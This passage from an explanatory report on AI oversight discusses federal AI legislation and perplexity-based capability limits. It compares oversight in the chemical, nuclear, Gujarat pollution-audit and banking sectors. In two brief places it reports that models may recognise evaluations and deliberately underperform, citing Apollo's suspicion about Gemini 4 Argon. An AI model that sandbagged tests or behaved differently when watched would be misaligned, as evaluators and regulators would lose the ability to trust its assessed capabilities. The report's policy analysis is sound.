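The third would remove the main weakness of METR's position at Anthropic, because a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators when they became inconvenient. That alone would not make the evaluators independent. Banks can't dismiss their supervisors, but they also don't choose them or pay them directly. A law that let AI companies choose and pay their evaluators would reproduce some of the problems that Congress tried to remove from company audits in 2002.

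Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This is a notable change of emphasis for Anthropic, whose leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That position rules out the kind of legal defence in Senate Bill 813.

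Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, but not on frontier safety. He thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, because a company could never pay for a large enough disaster, so the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't make it careful enough. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up the whole field.

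Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. For now, the company can reverse those steps, which is the same weakness the accord has.

The chances of a federal law improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that they could pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it. The president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Other companies may not help much, since Amodei's proposals met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

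Support among the people who build the models is broader than this suggests. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

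### How to measure a limit

Any law or agreement that limits AI's speed or ability needs a measurement that companies can't easily dispute, which is hard to get. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the law set the limit at twice the earlier rate, Anthropic could be well under or well over it, depending on the method.

On the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on ability instead of speed. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

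Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July statement. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then for a passage of *N* pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

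A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that always gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Because better models have lower perplexity, each limit would be a minimum that a company could not go below until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. It is a single number, and evaluators can calculate it without learning how the company trained the model, which would protect trade secrets. They would need to use the same test passages for every company and make sure that none of the passages were in any model's training data.

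Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed the July statement, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

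The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different dangers, and a limit would leave companies free to pursue the more dangerous kind of progress. Adding capability tests would close some of this gap, but a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, as Apollo suspected Gemini 4 Argon of doing.

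Companies would also have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard, which no formula can settle. If each company decided for itself, the limits would work much like the thresholds in the Seoul frameworks. If they decided together without a law, they would face the antitrust problem raised by joint limits on development.

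## What oversight bodies achieved in other industries

The AI companies' agreements with governments are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduced harm. Chemical makers, nuclear plants, Indian factories and American banks have been subject to outside checks for decades, and in three of the four cases researchers have compared companies under more scrutiny with similar ones under less. The effects range from no measurable change to an 80% fall in false reporting.

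### Responsible Care, a promise without a penalty

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so one company's accidents hurt careful companies too. In 1989 the industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt.

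The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for ignoring the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other.

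King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined polluted more than comparable companies that did not, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the safest reading is that joining did not speed up improvement.

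The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed its progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Membership may have weakened that pressure by making good and bad companies look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a smoke screen.

However, the comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey led Dow to join, its Louisiana plant would enter the programme too, even though nothing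 had changed in Louisiana.

An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. Some versions of the analysis showed a rise of 7% to 9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution. Their final estimate, in 2013, was an average increase of about 16% in toxicity-weighted pollution. The method assumes that what a company learns at a plant in one state doesn't help it reduce pollution at its plants in other states. If that is wrong, the programme probably did even worse than they estimated, because the estimate would include improvements that the programme didn't cause.

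### Fewer accidents, but no gain from certification

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

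The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure from regulators over pollution makes companies join without also making their plants safer. That is debatable, because a manager who expects inspectors may well improve both pollution control and safety.

Companies' own interests may explain why accidents fell and pollution did not. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its staff, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on people living nearby. Members that already wanted to avoid accidents could learn from each other how. DeepMind's treatment of its data workers improved in a similar way, because the company was willing to change but needed practical advice.

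King and Lenox thought that informed outsiders might have to check members and punish those that broke the rules. The association adopted part of this idea in 2005, when it began requiring certification by accredited auditing firms. The auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007 and return every three years. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from King's employer, the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

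Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after certification became compulsory, and neither found a significant effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, looked at emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at the frequency and severity of accidents.

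| Study | What it measured | Plants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Membership and toxic emissions, 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members improved no faster than others |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Membership and accidents, 1988–2001 | 2,963 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Certification and emissions, 1996–2010 | 821 | None that the study could detect |
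| Li and colleagues | Certification and accidents, 1996–2010 | 1,136 | None that was statistically significant |

An early draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests why certification achieved so little. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and working towards them, not whether its emissions were low, so a plant with high emissions could pass. Certification also had less to add as the law expanded to cover 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The draft found hints of an improvement in 2009 and 2010, so the effect may also have been too slow or too small to detect.

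The White House accord of September 2026 shares this weakness, since it asks assessors only whether a company's controls work as intended.

AI also has no agreed measure of harm equivalent to the public record of toxic releases. Members and non-members of Responsible Care had to report the same chemicals in the same units, which allowed researchers to discover that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. Nobody could do a comparable study of the AI accord, which has six signatories and no common count of incidents or dangerous capabilities.

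### Nuclear plants that insure each other

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No law required this, and the plants pay for INPO themselves. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the first detailed account of how safety changed after the accident and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The book's title refers to the plant owners' shared risk that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all.

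INPO works through a combination of three things:

1. **Peer inspection.** INPO periodically evaluates each plant, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes. Its inspectors have run plants themselves and know where problems tend to hide, according to the blogger Jack Devanney.
2. **Insurance.** Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all US reactors share the cost of compensating victims of a major accident. Devanney writes that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO and accepting its inspections.
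3. **A regulator in the background.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. By 2000 INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown, King and Lenox report.

Nuclear plant owners learn from inspections which plants are badly run, and shared insurance gives them a financial reason to care. If 50 owners had to split a $10 billion bill for an accident at one plant equally, for example, each would owe $200 million. An owner who ignores the others' complaints risks losing its insurance or facing action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, but they did not share the cost of accidents, and their safety program, Responsible Care, did not require outside certification until 2005.

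INPO was therefore never purely voluntary. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Devanney thinks little of the NRC's inspectors and believes INPO is far more effective, but even on this account, an act of Congress gave the owners their motive.

It is much harder to say how many accidents INPO prevented. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. Plants could also have become safer because of the regulator or the industry's growing experience. Rees's account of how INPO works makes its influence plausible but can't separate it from these other causes.

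Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that several years without one prove little. Lesser problems are more common, and they continued. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the NRC reported 14 special inspections in 2010 after troubling events, equipment problems and security failings at US plants. The group calls these events near-misses.

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, so they could inspect each other without a large bureaucracy. An AI disaster at one company would also damage the others' reputations and probably bring stricter laws for all of them. But no law makes OpenAI pay for harm caused by Anthropic's models, so neither has the direct financial interest in its rival's safety that nuclear plant owners have.

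Competition is another obstacle. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for one company's engineers to inspect another's plants closely. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. AI also changes much faster than nuclear plants do, so an inspector's experience goes out of date sooner.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would lack the government backing that INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, gets from its regulator. This is so at least in the United States, where the companies failed to get federal oversight for the new body. The European Commission could provide that backing for models sold in Europe. If the new body gave the Commission evidence that a member had ignored a serious warning, the Commission could restrict the model's sale. Nothing reported about the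 plan suggests that the companies intend such an arrangement.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

A court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit since 1996. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

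*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains why the system failed anyway. Factories could choose a lenient auditor, so auditors won business by being known as lenient. Factories also paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

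The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
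- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The results for fine dust and soot from boilers show how auditors had been cheating. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

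| Share of dust readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed 29% of readings under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because the terms of METR's work may matter more than the integrity of its staff, which arguments about evaluators often focus on.

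Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. In one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected the result, and the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

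The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, while the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants at least once. Accurate reports changed what factories did because they exposed the worst polluters to these penalties.

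The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They suspect that some would fail alone. Without repeat checks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor. Some separate evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

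Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own embedded evaluators, as companies chose their own auditors under the old system. METR avoids the old system's other main problem by taking no payment, but it still needs the company's consent to continue. Duflo and colleagues knew of no law that had changed auditors' incentives as fundamentally as their experiment did. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor only from a company's managers to its directors.

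AI companies could copy parts of the Gujarat system. A neutral body could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, much as the Health Effects Institute acts as an intermediary between vehicle makers and the scientists who study exhaust. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms took part in the second year, because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. But even random assignment among four evaluators would make leniency less profitable.

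The lack of an agreed measure in AI evaluation is a more serious difference. A repeat check in Gujarat could prove an auditor wrong because both measured the same chemical against the same limit. Two honest teams might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, so a mismatch would not show that either had been lenient. Bonuses for agreement could push evaluators towards the safest conventional answer.

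Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, so the repeat visits were unannounced. AI evaluators face a similar problem when the model itself detects signs that it is being tested and may behave differently.

### Closer supervision and safer banks

Bank supervisors have powers that no AI evaluator has, and some work inside the banks they examine. Anthropic compared METR's team to these resident examiners, so research on bank supervision is directly relevant to Anthropic's plan.

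Supervisors concentrate on large, complicated or risky banks, which makes their effect hard to measure. A simple comparison might show that closely watched banks are in more trouble, even if supervision helped them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addressed this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into districts. Supervisors' time records showed that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk.

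Bank supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district, so two similar banks with $20 billion in assets can get different amounts of supervision because of where they are. A study that matched banks in this way found that those with more supervision made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

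The extra safety may still have reduced shareholders' returns. In an earlier summary, Hirtle and colleagues reported that the closely supervised banks' shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, itself a bank supervisor, so they had some interest in a favourable answer. However, a review on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes studies that used other sources of variation in supervision, such as a bank's distance from its supervisor's office, and also found that banks supervised more closely had less volatile income.

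These studies measure the effect of more supervision on banks that were all supervised to some degree. They don't show the effect of introducing supervision where there was none, which is closer to the position of AI companies. Supervision also doesn't prevent every failure. Several US banks suffered runs in March 2023, and Starling Insights' *Assessing the Impact of Supervision* (2024) quotes Hirtle and Kovner as listing poor risk management and governance lapses among the causes.

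The result on growth is encouraging for anyone who fears that outsiders will slow a company down, but it may not apply to AI companies. A bank that turns down a bad loan loses little to its rivals, whereas an AI company that delays a model by two months may lose customers permanently. Bank supervisors can also measure capital and bad loans in dollars and order a bank to change its practices, while METR has no comparable figures and can only publish its concerns.

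### Deference inside the New York Fed

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what was wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim interviewed dozens of employees, and his findings, which were meant to stay secret, later became public. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that the New York Fed's own culture turned out to be the greatest obstacle to overseeing the largest banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened findings by forcing a consensus.

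Beim also found that examiners working inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought avoiding confrontation would help. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report's descriptions of "excessive deference" and a reluctance "to press changes on the supervised banks". Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

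These findings come from interviews at a single institution soon after a disaster, when staff had reason to blame their managers. They don't measure how much harm the deference did. They are also compatible with the statistical studies, because examiners could reduce a bank's risks somewhat and still be too timid about the largest ones.

The Beim report is troubling for AI oversight because the New York Fed's examiners were better protected than METR's staff are. A bank could not choose or dismiss its examiners, and they had legal authority. They still became deferential, apparently because they worked closely with bankers whose cooperation they needed. A law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators would not remove this pressure, which METR already felt in its spring pilot.

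Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so. The public couldn't tell that bank examiners were watering down their findings, because those findings normally stay confidential. AI evaluators can be more open. METR, for example, publishes its main conclusions and lists important evidence it had to leave out. But readers can spot excessive deference only if someone else has seen the same evidence, and no other outside evaluator has access to Anthropic as broad as METR's.
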